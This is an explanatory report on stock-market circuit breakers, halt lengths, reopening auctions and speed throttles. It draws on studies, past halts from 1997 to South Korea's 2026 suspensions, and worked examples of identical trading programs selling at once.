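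Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but an academic study of European shares found similar behaviour. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two large venues. As prices approached the threshold, trading slowed and became less aggressive, volatility eased, and falling prices began to recover. The results were similar whether high-frequency traders were more or less active.

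### When identical programs know the rule

None of these studies covers a market full of identical programs, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose many copies of one program hold shares, and selling them all would push the price down by 1.5 percentage points. Trading halts once the price has fallen 5 percent, and each copy wants to sell just before then. If they all start selling when the price is down 4.9 percent, the first few sales trigger the halt and most of the copies are stuck. A designer who foresees this will make the program sell at 4.8 percent, but every copy will then do the same, and their sales will still trigger the halt before most of them can sell.

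| Fall at which all copies start to sell | Room left before the halt | Proportion of their shares sold before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.1 points | 7% |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | 33% |
| 4.0% | 1.0 points | 67% |
| 3.5% | 1.5 points | 100% |
| 3.0% | 2.0 points | 100%, and the price stops at 4.5% |

The copies can sell more shares by starting earlier, until they start at a fall of 3.5 percent. At that point every copy can sell before the halt, so none has a reason to start earlier still. The effective threshold is the official one minus the amount the whole group moves the price. If the group is large enough to move the price by 5 points, no starting point is early enough, and the copies have a reason to sell at the first sign of a fall.

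The unravelling stops sooner if waiting out the halt costs less than joining the rush. In the example, shares sell on average for about 0.75 points less than the price at which the selling began. A program that would lose 0.3 percent by waiting out a 15-minute halt should therefore keep its shares, but it should sell if the market would close for the day and that would cost it 2 percent. This may be why the signs of a magnet effect were clearest before China's 7 percent threshold, which closed the market for the day, and absent before European interruptions of a few minutes. The working group's report suggests that the threat of an early close may also have added to the selling after the first American halt in 1997.

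Even a long closure doesn't have to start a rush to sell. If the other copies keep their shares, a price that is down 3.5 percent may have only a one-in-ten chance of falling the full 5 percent that triggers a halt, and selling wouldn't be worthwhile. If the others sell, a halt is almost certain. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as in a bank run, where customers withdraw money because they expect others to. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes runs in share markets as coordination failures of this kind and notes that circuit breakers are the usual tool for containing them.

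If trading halts when the price is down 5 percent, traders who differ from one another would start selling at different points, some at 2 percent and some at 4.5, which gives buyers time to arrive in between. Identical programs would all start at once. Their speed matters less than their similarity, because a single program that can sell within a microsecond can safely wait until the price is down 4.99 percent, but a hundred equally fast copies cannot all sell first.

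### Wider gaps between thresholds

When China's market reopened on 7 January, the index was down 5.38 percent, 1.62 points short of the 7 percent fall that would close the market for the day. The programs in the example could have pushed the index down nearly that much further on their own. The first two American halt levels are 6 points apart, which leaves much more room for selling to run out and buyers to return.

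Thresholds also have to suit the market's normal volatility, and China set tighter limits than the US on a much more volatile market. Gulf Times' *China open to circuit breaker tweaks as analysts see flaws* reports that the CSI 300 moved by 5 percent or more 20 times between the start of June and early September 2015, and that half of those moves exceeded 7 percent. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more below its previous close only 16 times from 1962 to early 2021.

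Wider thresholds are still public and apply equally to everyone, so they reduce predictability and fairness only a little. But trading continues for longer when there are no buyers left, as in May 2010.

### Random and secret thresholds

An exchange could instead draw the threshold at random each morning, between 4 and 6 percent, and keep it secret until trading stops. With a fixed threshold of 5 percent, a trader who sees the price down 4.9 percent knows that a further fall of 0.1 percentage points will stop trading. With a random threshold, the chance that the same fall will stop trading is about 9 percent, so there is no known level that everyone needs to sell ahead of.

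But copies of one program calculate the same best response to the same odds. A halt could now come at 4 percent, so the copies in the example would have to start selling at 2.5 percent to be sure of finishing before it, a point earlier than before. Randomness works better against varied traders, whose different attitudes to risk lead them to sell at different times.

Keeping the threshold secret and changing it each day also makes halts harder to plan for. A broker cannot tell customers when they might lose access to the market, and a fund may be able to sell after a 5.5 percent fall on Monday but not after a 4.1 percent fall on Tuesday. Investors who lose money may suspect that the exchange chose the threshold to suit someone. The exchange could address that suspicion by giving the threshold to a regulator before trading opens and publishing it afterwards.

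A threshold can also be fixed but secret. Clapham found no magnet effect with either disclosed or undisclosed thresholds, so the result doesn't show whether secrecy would reduce the effect where it exists. Traders can narrow down a secret threshold by studying past halts, so secrecy gives an advantage to firms with the best data and to anyone who gets the number from an insider.

Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, told Vereckey that a trigger should not depend on price alone and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. He saw no obvious signs of it as the S&P 500 neared a 7 percent fall in March 2020. Traders would find it harder to anticipate such a trigger, but also harder to check whether the exchange had applied it properly.

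### Bands that allow trading inside them

A price band gives sellers less reason to hurry than a halt does, because they can still trade if a buyer appears inside the band. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that, in a simulated market, a band and a circuit breaker limited a fall about equally well when both used the same price range and time window. With the band, though, many sell orders piled up around its lower edge.

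A seller who expects the price to reach the edge of the allowed price range has a reason to join the queue there before everyone else. The fastest firms have the advantage, and a pension fund may wait behind them without selling anything. Speed is less of an advantage when a halt ends with a call auction.

Evidence from daily price limits, which stay fixed for the whole day, is mixed. Arak and Cook found that prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to reverse near the limit, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015). For Chinese shares, several studies listed in *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) found a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach a limit, at the upper limit, but a weak one, or even a slowdown, at the lower. If fear of being unable to trade were the main cause, the lower limit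 should attract prices at least as strongly as the upper.

*Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) offers another explanation for why prices move toward the upper limit. It found that large investors in China pushed share prices up to the daily limit and sold at a profit the next day. This strategy depends on a limit that everyone knows and that stays fixed until the close, whereas the American bands for single shares can move within minutes.

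## How long should a halt last, and how should trading restart?

A halt can help only if something has changed by the time trading restarts. New buyers may have arrived, a firm may have found a faulty program, traders may have raised the cash they owe, or a company may have denied a false report. The table gives rough estimates of how long each of these takes.

| What has to happen | Time needed | Suitable interruption |
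|---|---|---|
| Programs cancel old orders, and market makers' programs return | Seconds | A very short pause, like CME's five-second one in 2010 |
| New buyers notice the low price, check the news and decide | 5 to 20 minutes | The five-minute pause for one American share, or the 15-minute market-wide halt |
| A firm finds and stops a faulty program | Minutes to an hour | A block on that firm, while everyone else carries on |
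| A company confirms or denies a report | Minutes to several hours | A halt that officials can extend until the company answers |
| Traders raise cash to meet margin calls | Hours to a day | A halt of an hour or more, or an early close |

American market-wide halts have become much shorter. The MWCB Working Group recounts that in 1996 the exchanges cut the one-hour halt to 30 minutes and the two-hour halt to one hour, because new technology let firms deal with large order imbalances faster. Halts at the two lower levels now last 15 minutes. But technology hasn't made banks much faster at deciding whether to lend to a frightened customer, so today's halts help traders who need cash less than halts were meant to in the Brady report.

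False news is the hardest case for a halt of fixed length. On 22 November 2016 a fake press release claimed that Vinci, a French construction company, would restate its accounts and had dismissed its finance chief. The shares fell more than 18 percent before trading stopped, according to Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko in *Beyond Circuit Breakers*. If trading restarts before the company replies, traders know no more than they did when the halt began.

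Making every halt long enough for the slowest of these tasks would lock investors in and give them a stronger reason to sell before a halt starts.

### When traders still hold the same view

Suppose an exchange halts trading just as the 400 LLM agents in the earlier example read a bad headline. Each holds 300 shares and decides whether to trade once every four minutes. During a five-second pause, only about eight decide to sell, and the other 392 sell after trading restarts. During a five-minute pause, all 400 decide to sell, and orders to sell 120,000 shares are waiting when it ends. Without the halt, those sales would have been spread over four minutes. The longer pause makes them happen all at once, which helps only if enough buy orders have also built up.

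Let *S* be the number of shares for sale, *D* the number that waiting buyers want at close to the last price, and *b* the number that newly arriving buyers want each minute. To match all the sellers at about that price, the halt must last at least:

*T* = (*S* − *D*) / *b*

If buyers already want 6,000 shares and new ones want 6,000 more each minute, the halt has to last 19 minutes. If the likely buyers use the same model as the sellers and have read the same headline, *b* is close to zero and no halt is long enough. The halt then only postpones the fall in price, which has to continue until someone with a different view wants the shares.

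An exchange doesn't know *S* or *b* when a halt begins, but it can set a minimum length, watch incoming orders, and extend the halt if sellers still greatly outnumber buyers.

### Reopening a one-sided book

A call auction suits this approach because it shows how far apart buyers and sellers are before they trade. In the earlier example, trading in the $100 share paused at $95, the lower edge of its price band. Suppose sellers enter market orders for 10,000 shares during the pause.

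| Auction price | Shares buyers want after 5 minutes | Shares buyers want after 10 minutes, if new buyers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| $93 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $92 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| $90 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| $86 | 12,000 | 16,000 |

After five minutes, the highest price at which all 10,000 shares can sell is $86. Exchanges usually set a price collar, the range of prices within which the auction may execute. Suppose the collar's lower edge is $90. The auction can't sell all the shares at that price, so the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and moves the lower edge to $85.

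If buyers willing to pay up to $92 arrive for another 4,000 shares, all 10,000 shares sell at $90. If no more buyers arrive, the shares sell at $86, which the wider collar now allows. The extension gives buyers more time without holding the price up permanently.

During the auction, exchanges commonly publish the price at which orders would trade if the auction ended at that moment. A fast trader could enter a large buy order to raise this price, then cancel it just before the end. Many European exchanges therefore end their auctions at a random moment within a short window. A trader who waits until the last second of a 30-second window to cancel has about a 97 percent chance of being too late.

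Ending the auction at a random time guards against fast traders but not against traders that respond alike, since 400 agents that want to sell will still want to sell whenever the auction ends.

### 24 August 2015

Events in American markets on 24 August 2015 showed how much the restart matters. Fears of a slowdown in China had set off a global sell-off, and the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late and by hand. Between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., more than 20 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 and more than 40 percent of those in the Nasdaq-100 fell to at least 10 percent below their previous close, according to an SEC study reported by The Trade. The S&P 500 itself fell less than the 7 percent needed to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

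Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule for single securities, produced 1,278 pauses that day, mostly in exchange-traded products. The largest group of these products is exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of products affected at 327, and many of them paused several times. Market makers normally work out what an ETF is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or had unreliable prices.

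Narrow collars help explain the repeated pauses. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most American ETFs, used collars of 1, 2 or 5 percent. In the example above, a 1 percent collar around $95 would stop the auction price from falling below $94.05, where buyers want only 3,000 shares. If the exchange reopens trading at that price anyway, 7,000 shares remain for sale. The buyers at $93 and $90 take all but 2,000 of them. The next buyer bids $86, which is below the new 5 percent band's lower limit of $89.35, so the share enters a limit state and trading pauses again 15 seconds later.

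In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC staff members Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for what the paused funds had in common. Of 1,569 ETFs, 302 had paused. After excluding funds with special price bands or missing data, they compared 231 that paused with 695 that did not.

| Quarter of funds with the most | Compared with the quarter with the least |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 21 times as likely to pause |
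| Extra trading volume that morning | 7 times as likely |
| Loss of waiting orders that morning | 5 times as likely |
| Trading relative to size on ordinary days | A third as likely |

A fund's size and its usual dollar volume and order book depth did not consistently predict whether its trading would pause, so a fund with a deep order book in July could still run short of buyers in August.

The strong link with the S&P 500 is consistent with traders responding alike. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors sell funds that track the whole market when they want to get out of American shares quickly. Automated trading is also heavier in these funds. But the data did not identify the traders, so the link could reflect either similar programs or large numbers of worried people.

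Nearly four-fifths of the paused funds in the sample had their first pause before 9:45 a.m. This wave of pauses occurred even though price bands were then double their normal width at the opening, a practice the exchanges ended in February 2020.

They had changed the restart much sooner. In December 2015, NYSE (2015) announced that NYSE Arca's collars would widen to 3, 5 and 10 percent. The exchange described the change in the Federal Register (2015) as a response to 24 August. In January 2017, the SEC approved an amendment to the Limit Up-Limit Down plan that keeps a share paused until its main listing exchange has reopened it, even if that takes more than ten minutes, according to the Federal Register (2017). Previously, other venues could restart trading without waiting for the listing exchange's auction.

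NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* describes the new procedure. The first pause and the first extension each last a full five minutes. After that, the exchange can reopen the share as soon as its orders match within the collar, which widens every five minutes. On NYSE Arca, the collar widens only in the direction of the imbalance, so a surplus of sellers lowers the bottom edge and leaves the top unchanged. The SEC approved this partly because it expected fewer repeat pauses.

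After the four market-wide halts in March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange reopened funds using collars with extensions, and Nasdaq did not. According to the MWCB Working Group, the funds without extensions were more likely to pause again within five minutes, and also within 30. The exchanges list different funds, which may explain some of the difference, but the result matches what the worked example would predict. Nasdaq has since added extensions.

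### The American halts of March 2020

All four halts came within ten days, as investors took in the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The percentages below are falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell again | 8.01% down | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell again | 9.58% down | 9.5% down |
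| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower and recovered, then fell in the last 35 minutes | 12.18% down | 12% down |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 9.83% down | 5.2% down |

The halts did not end the falls, and the index closed below its 7 percent threshold on three of the four days. This is not surprising, because a 15-minute halt could not change the news about the virus.

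The restarts went fairly smoothly. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, so some investors waited up to half an hour. In most groups of securities, rising prices caused more of the pauses that followed than falling prices did. On the three days when the halt came near the opening, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as an ordinary opening auction in January, so buyers and sellers had not disappeared. But the five busiest firms usually handled a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones. A restart that relies on a few firms could go badly if those firms respond alike.

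The exchanges and trading firms in the working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges is similarly favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is more mixed. It found that volatility and the gap between the best buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, including purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Those purchases are the best sign that the halts brought in buyers. The working group also recorded high volatility at first, which then eased, so the findings are compatible. However, nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt, and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures at the same time.

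As a result of that experience, since October 2020 index futures have reopened ten minutes into a 15-minute halt. This gives share traders a market price to refer to when they enter their auction orders.

### South Korea's halts in 2026

The American market-wide rule has halted trading on five days since 1988. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's exchange halted trading in KOSPI shares for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

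Prices fell beyond the 8 percent threshold on at least two of the days with halts. On 23 June the KOSPI lost nearly 10 percent during trading (The Jerusalem Post, *Drama in Seoul*). On 29 July, after the eighth halt, it was down more than 10 percent at one point (EconoTimes, *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%*, 2026). On 15 October the exchange also halted the KOSDAQ, its market for smaller, mostly technology companies (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026).

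The tenth halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening. The index was then down 8.55 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). At 9:34, shortly after trading resumed, the exchange activated its "sidecar", which suspends program trading (computer-placed orders for baskets of shares) for five minutes. The exchange does this when index futures fall by at least 5 percent for at least a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The halt had therefore not returned the market to normal, although prices may have partly recovered.

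The timing may explain why. The fall on 6 November followed an overnight slump in American technology shares, as investors worried that the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that a halt on 8 June, also shortly after the opening, followed losses on Wall Street the week before. Investors had already had hours or days to read the news, so they learned little during a 20-minute halt. A halt is more useful when news breaks during the trading day. This may have happened on 13 July, when trading halted in the early afternoon and The Korea Times linked the halt to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

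Some of the falls partly undid earlier rises. The fifth halt, on 26 June, came a day after the index rose 5.42 percent, according to Prokerala's *Seoul bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (2026) reports that a fall of more than 6 percent on 25 November, which did not reach the threshold, reversed the previous day's rally. In a market that moves this much, an 8 percent fall is weaker evidence that trading has broken down than it would be in a calmer one.

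Nobody has shown that identical programs caused these falls or the American ones of March 2020. Press reports attribute the Korean falls to profit-taking, fighting in the Middle East, interest rates and doubts about spending on AI. Any of these could make many kinds of people and programs sell on the same day. The halts are still useful evidence about how to restart trading when many traders want to sell, whatever their reasons.

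### What fast traders do around a halt

Kemler and colleagues examined 125 automatic halts in French shares, 42 after a fall and 83 after a rise. Their data record every order and trade in 2016 to the microsecond. In most markets, researchers have to guess which orders come from high-frequency traders, but this team had labels from the French financial regulator, which sorts the firms on Euronext Paris into pure high-frequency traders, investment banks that also trade at high frequency, and everyone else.

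Euronext's halts are call auctions of at least three minutes, which the exchange extends if the price is still outside the permitted range. The table shows each group's average purchases minus sales during the 42 falls, so a minus sign means the group sold more than it bought.

| Group | Five minutes before | Start of the halt | Call auction | Five minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure high-frequency traders | −€143,000 | −€1,000 | −€12,000 | +€54,000 |
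| Investment banks | −€474,000 | −€150,000 | −€148,000 | −€266,000 |
| Everyone else | −€384,000 | −€40,000 | −€169,000 | +€41,000 |

Kemler and colleagues conclude that slower traders did most to cause the halts, particularly when prices fell, and that high-frequency traders had a stabilising role, especially once trading resumed. The €54,000 of purchases after the restart only weakly support the second claim, because results varied so much between halts that an average of this size could easily be due to chance, and in the median case these firms were still selling slightly. They also placed fewer limit orders during the halt and relied more on market orders, which take liquidity from other traders. After price rises, the pure high-frequency traders bought a little more on average when trading resumed, while the other two groups sold, which pushed against the rise.

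The claim about slower traders also depends on the measure. Before a fall, they were the largest sellers in the median case, but the investment banks sold more on average. Every sale needs a buyer, so the three groups' average net sales should add up to zero, but in the five minutes before a fall they add up to about €1 million. Some trades must be missing or counted differently, which is a reason to rely more on the broad pattern than on any single figure.

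In that pattern, the investment banks sold before, during and after the halt. Kemler and colleagues infer that a halt may not stop every trader from following a falling price. Most of the halted shares were cheap and volatile. High-frequency traders usually avoid such shares, so they may behave differently in the shares of large companies.

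## Can trading be slowed instead of stopped?

Unlike a halt, a throttle lets both buyers and sellers keep trading. Exchanges introduced most of their throttles to protect their computers or to remove the fastest firms' advantage. Crashes were rarely the main concern, so each throttle's likely effect in a crash needs checking.

### Message limits, order fees and resting times

Like Deutsche Börse, CME's bond-trading platform BrokerTec limits how many messages each connection can send over a fixed interval, according to CME Group's *BrokerTec EU MTF Operational Parameters Annex* (2024). Such a limit works well against a runaway program. In the earlier example, a limit of 250 messages a second would cut the orders sent during the supervisor's 10 seconds from 10,000 to 2,500. But it wouldn't stop 400 agents from each sending one sell order, because each agent would stay far below any limit. It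 may also slow market makers, who send many messages. At 250 messages a second, a market maker with 1,000 waiting orders would need about four seconds to cancel them one by one.

Fees on excess orders have a similar weakness. European venues calculate each member's ratio of orders to trades, and CME Group has a rule on this ratio for EBS, its currency-trading platform. Suppose an exchange allows 100 orders per trade and charges one cent for each order above that. A market maker that enters 50,000 orders and completes 200 trades pays $300. Each of the 400 agents enters one order, which trades at once, and pays nothing. The fee also discourages market makers at a bad time, because it rises when prices are jumping and they have to replace their orders most often.

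A minimum resting time prevents traders from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set period. According to Finextra's *Thomson Reuters bids to ward off FX predators*, it is meant to give others a fair chance of trading with every displayed order. But it exposes whoever placed the order to losses. If the minimum is 5 milliseconds and news breaks after 1, the order stays at the old price for another 4, which is ample time for a fast trader to take it. Market makers offer worse prices to compensate for this risk.

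EBS has been moving away from resting times. *EBS to Speed Up Market Data* (Lambert, 2023) reported plans to cut the minimum from 20 milliseconds to 5 for the main currency pairs, and from 500 to 50 for some currency forwards. CME later said the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, according to *CME Group Sees Significant Improvements in Liquidity and Execution Metrics* (Low, 2024). This is weak evidence against resting times, because CME was promoting its own platform and had also introduced faster data and finer price steps.

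In a crash, a minimum resting time of a few milliseconds would keep some buy orders in the book slightly longer, but it cannot make anyone place new ones. In May 2010, buyers withdrew over several hours.

### The race to trade on stale prices

The best-developed case for slowing markets down is about a different problem, the race between traders to be fastest. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that track the S&P 500, E-mini futures and the large fund SPY. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a minute, but the correlation drops to about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds and close to zero over one millisecond, because one price moves before the other has caught up.

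In that gap, market makers' waiting orders in the slower market are still at old prices, and the first trader to reach them makes an almost certain profit. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. As firms became much faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed.

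A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose six equally fast firms trade a share. One is the market maker, and the other five wait for its orders to become stale. When the share's value jumps, the market maker tries to cancel while the other five try to trade. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, in effectively random order, so the market maker loses five races out of six.

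Investors trade with the market maker 100 times an hour, one share at a time, and each trade earns it *h* cents. Ten times an hour the value jumps by 5 cents, and whoever trades against the stale order gains 5 − *h*. Any firm can switch roles, so the market maker must earn as much as each of its rivals:

100*h* − 10(5 − *h*) × 5/6 = 10(5 − *h*) × 1/6

This simplifies to 100*h* = 10(5 − *h*), so *h* is about 0.45 cents. With *N* firms the two fractions become (*N* − 1)/*N* and 1/*N*, which still add up to one, so *h* does not depend on *N*. Investors pay for the races through worse prices, although nobody in the model has private information.

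### How a batch auction removes the race

Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions, which replace continuous trading with a call auction every tenth of a second, for example.

Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $100.00 when the futures price shows that they are now worth $100.05. In continuous trading, the fastest firm buys them at $100.00. In a batch auction, five firms bid for the same 100 shares, and each must outbid the others to win, which pushes the price up to about $100.05. The market maker loses almost nothing, and it may have cancelled its offer before the auction.

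Speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction, since a fast firm may get its order in while a slower one misses the deadline. *Libra* (2019) gives the chance that two traders end up in the same batch as (*L* − *d*)/*L*, where *L* is the length of the batch interval and *d* is the slower trader's delay. If the slower trader is one millisecond behind, the chance is 50 percent with a 2-millisecond batch and 99 percent with a 100-millisecond batch. With the longer batch, a lead of 10 microseconds would help in only one race in 10,000.

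### How common are these races?

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured races directly, using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary order-book data omit the losers of a race, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the book.

| Races in shares of the 100 largest companies | Result |
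|---|---|
| Races per share each day | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Proportion of trading volume | About 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six busiest firms | 82% |

In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. But the small gains added up, and Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. They divided race profits by what investors pay through the gap between buying and selling prices. The result is a good estimate of how much races add to trading costs in London, but nobody has observed costs falling by that much after a rule change.

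### Fixed and random delays

The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, 35 to 70 times the margin by which the fastest trader usually wins a race in London. The delay helps because it gives IEX time to react to price changes elsewhere and adjust certain waiting orders before fast traders reach them. It does not change which incoming order arrives first, since all of them are delayed equally.

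The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016 despite opposition from Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS (Fortune, 2016). In September 2025 it also approved an options exchange with the same delay. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged that decision in court and lost on 29 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The court accepted the SEC's findings that races to trade at stale prices harm the options market and that IEX's software targets them accurately.

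Currency platforms went further and made the order of arrival partly random. ParFX, which launched in 2013 with the backing of large banks, delays every order by a random 20 to 80 milliseconds. If two traders' delays are independent and every length is equally likely, a trader *d* milliseconds behind still arrives first with probability (1 − *d*/60)²/2. That is almost half for a trader 10 microseconds behind and one in eight for a trader 30 milliseconds behind.

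Euromoney's *Thomson Reuters to trial randomization on FX matching platform* reports that EBS instead collected messages for a random one to three milliseconds, put each institution's messages in a separate row, and took messages from each row in turn. Without separate rows, a firm could improve its odds by sending the same order many times.

A decade later, the platforms disagreed about whether this had been worthwhile. Szalay (2023) reported in *Has the Randomisation Experiment in FX Succeeded?* that EBS was shortening its window from 3–5 milliseconds back to 1–3, while its main rival, LSEG's Matching, was extending randomisation to another product. EBS argued that a shorter window works as well because most orders that join a batch now arrive sooner. In April 2026, EBS suspended the window for two contracts on the Brazilian real, according to CME Group (2026).

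These delays would do little about correlated selling. If 400 programs sell on the same signal, IEX's cable delays all their orders by 350 microseconds, so they still arrive together. ParFX would spread them over 60 milliseconds, which is far too short for new human buyers to arrive.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions for many years, though at much longer intervals than Budish and his co-authors suggest. Tseng (2024) reports in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume* that the exchange shortened the intervals from 25 seconds to 20 in July 2013 and from 10 to 5 in December 2014. On 23 March 2020 it moved to continuous trading, keeping auctions only for the opening and close. In *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018), the exchange gave its reasons as efficiency, transparency and the practice of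 other major markets.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the switch as an ideal test. The Trade reports that the firm found narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, steadier prices and more trading after the switch.

The test did not cleanly isolate the effect of the switch. It happened during the pandemic crash, when prices and trading volumes were changing everywhere, and the exchange introduced market orders and adjusted its volatility interruptions on the same day. Citadel Securities also profits from continuous trading. The result is reasonable evidence that investors dislike waiting five seconds to trade, but weak evidence about whether they mind waiting a tenth of a second.

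In Europe, venues such as Cboe Europe run short auctions throughout the day alongside continuous trading. These auctions expanded after the European Union capped trading on venues that don't display orders, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that they gained business between 2022 and 2025 while continuous trading on public order books declined. The auctions set their prices between the best buying and selling prices in the wider market, so the auction price has to fall if those prices collapse. Their popularity therefore doesn't show how a market with only batch auctions would cope with a crash.

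### 400 sellers and too few buyers

Suppose 400 traders each send a market order to sell 100 shares at the same moment, after the share last traded at $100. They are selling 40,000 shares in total, and the order book contains these buy orders:

| Buy price | Shares wanted | Total wanted at this price or higher |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $99.80 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| $99.60 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
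| $99.00 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| $98.00 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $95.00 | 15,000 | 45,000 |

The exchange could execute the orders as they arrive, collect them in one batch, or delay each by a random time of up to a minute. With random delays, the outcome depends on how many new buyers arrive during that minute. In the table, each new buyer is assumed to bid $100.

| Rule | Lowest price | Average price for sellers |
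|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | $95.00 | $97.97 |
| One batch auction | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| Spread over a minute, no new buyers | $95.00 | $97.97 |
| Spread over a minute, new buyers want 200 shares a second | $98.00 | $99.32 |
| Spread over a minute, new buyers want 500 shares a second | $99.60 | $99.94 |

In continuous trading, the 20 fastest traders sell at $100 and the 100 slowest at $95. In the batch auction, everyone sells at the same price, so nobody gains by being early. But the price still falls to $95, because it takes a price that low to find buyers for 40,000 shares. The sellers as a group receive $118,800 less than in continuous trading, because buyers who had offered up to $100 now pay only $95.

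Spreading the sell orders over a minute doesn't prevent the price drop by itself either. Without new buyers, the price still reaches $95, but after a minute instead of at once. If new buyers want 500 shares a second, they take 30,000 of the 40,000 shares in that minute, and the existing buy orders have to absorb only 10,000.

A one-minute batch auction with the same new buyers would sell all the shares at $99.60, the same lowest price as a halt followed by a reopening auction. In both cases, the benefit comes from the extra time. In a tenth of a second, new buyers offer to buy only 50 more shares.

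*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of supply and demand. Batching softens an order's effect on the price only if the order is smaller than the amount the market usually trades in one interval. A stock that trades 60,000 times a minute, one share at a time, trades 100 shares in a tenth of a second, the size of just one of the 400 orders. The paper concludes that batch auctions would do little for stability unless they took place about once an hour.

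In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would make mini flash crashes less likely, because market makers who no longer fear losing races would place more orders. The argument is plausible for one large order in a thin order book. Batching would also help somewhat against 400 sellers if the market makers stayed, but deeper order books on ordinary days did not prevent the flash crash of 2010.

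Random delays help least when agents are slow. In the earlier example, the 400 LLM agents' orders already arrive over four minutes. Adding a random delay of up to a minute would make the selling start more gradually and last longer, but it would not lower the peak rate of selling.

### What slowing costs

Any delay long enough to bring in human buyers also slows the price's response to genuine news. If a company admits fraud and its shares are really worth $95, spreading the sales over a minute lets the first sellers get $99.60 from buyers who haven't heard the news. Even short batches make everyone wait, including traders for whom waiting is expensive, as *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* points out. The average wait in a tenth-of-a-second batch is 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a pension fund, but the objection is much stronger against a one-minute delay.

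Traders can also avoid a throttle by going elsewhere. If one exchange delays orders by a minute and another does not, the 400 sellers will use the other exchange, and the buyers will probably follow them. A long delay would therefore have to apply to every venue, as price bands for American shares do.

The evidence on short delays is less clear. Both main currency platforms lost a great deal of business after they introduced random delays, and ParFX never became large. The delays were probably not the main cause of the decline, because trading on EBS had already fallen by 46 percent in the year to October 2012, before any of the three platforms used them, and banks were also matching more customers' orders internally. One former head of trading at a bank told Szalay that the platforms would not have survived without the delays.

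The hardest objection is that a market maker whose cancellation has to wait in a batch may lose to traders who would have been too slow in continuous trading. Mark Bruce of EBS made this point in Euromoney's *FX industry divided on randomization*, and said that EBS was therefore planning to process cancellations first. IEX's options exchange can also protect market makers by cancelling or repricing their stale orders. In a statement to Global Trading (2025), Citadel Securities called this a "quote-canceling scheme" that takes money from investors. The SEC accepted that IEX's rule favours some market makers over other traders, but expected it to reduce the races.

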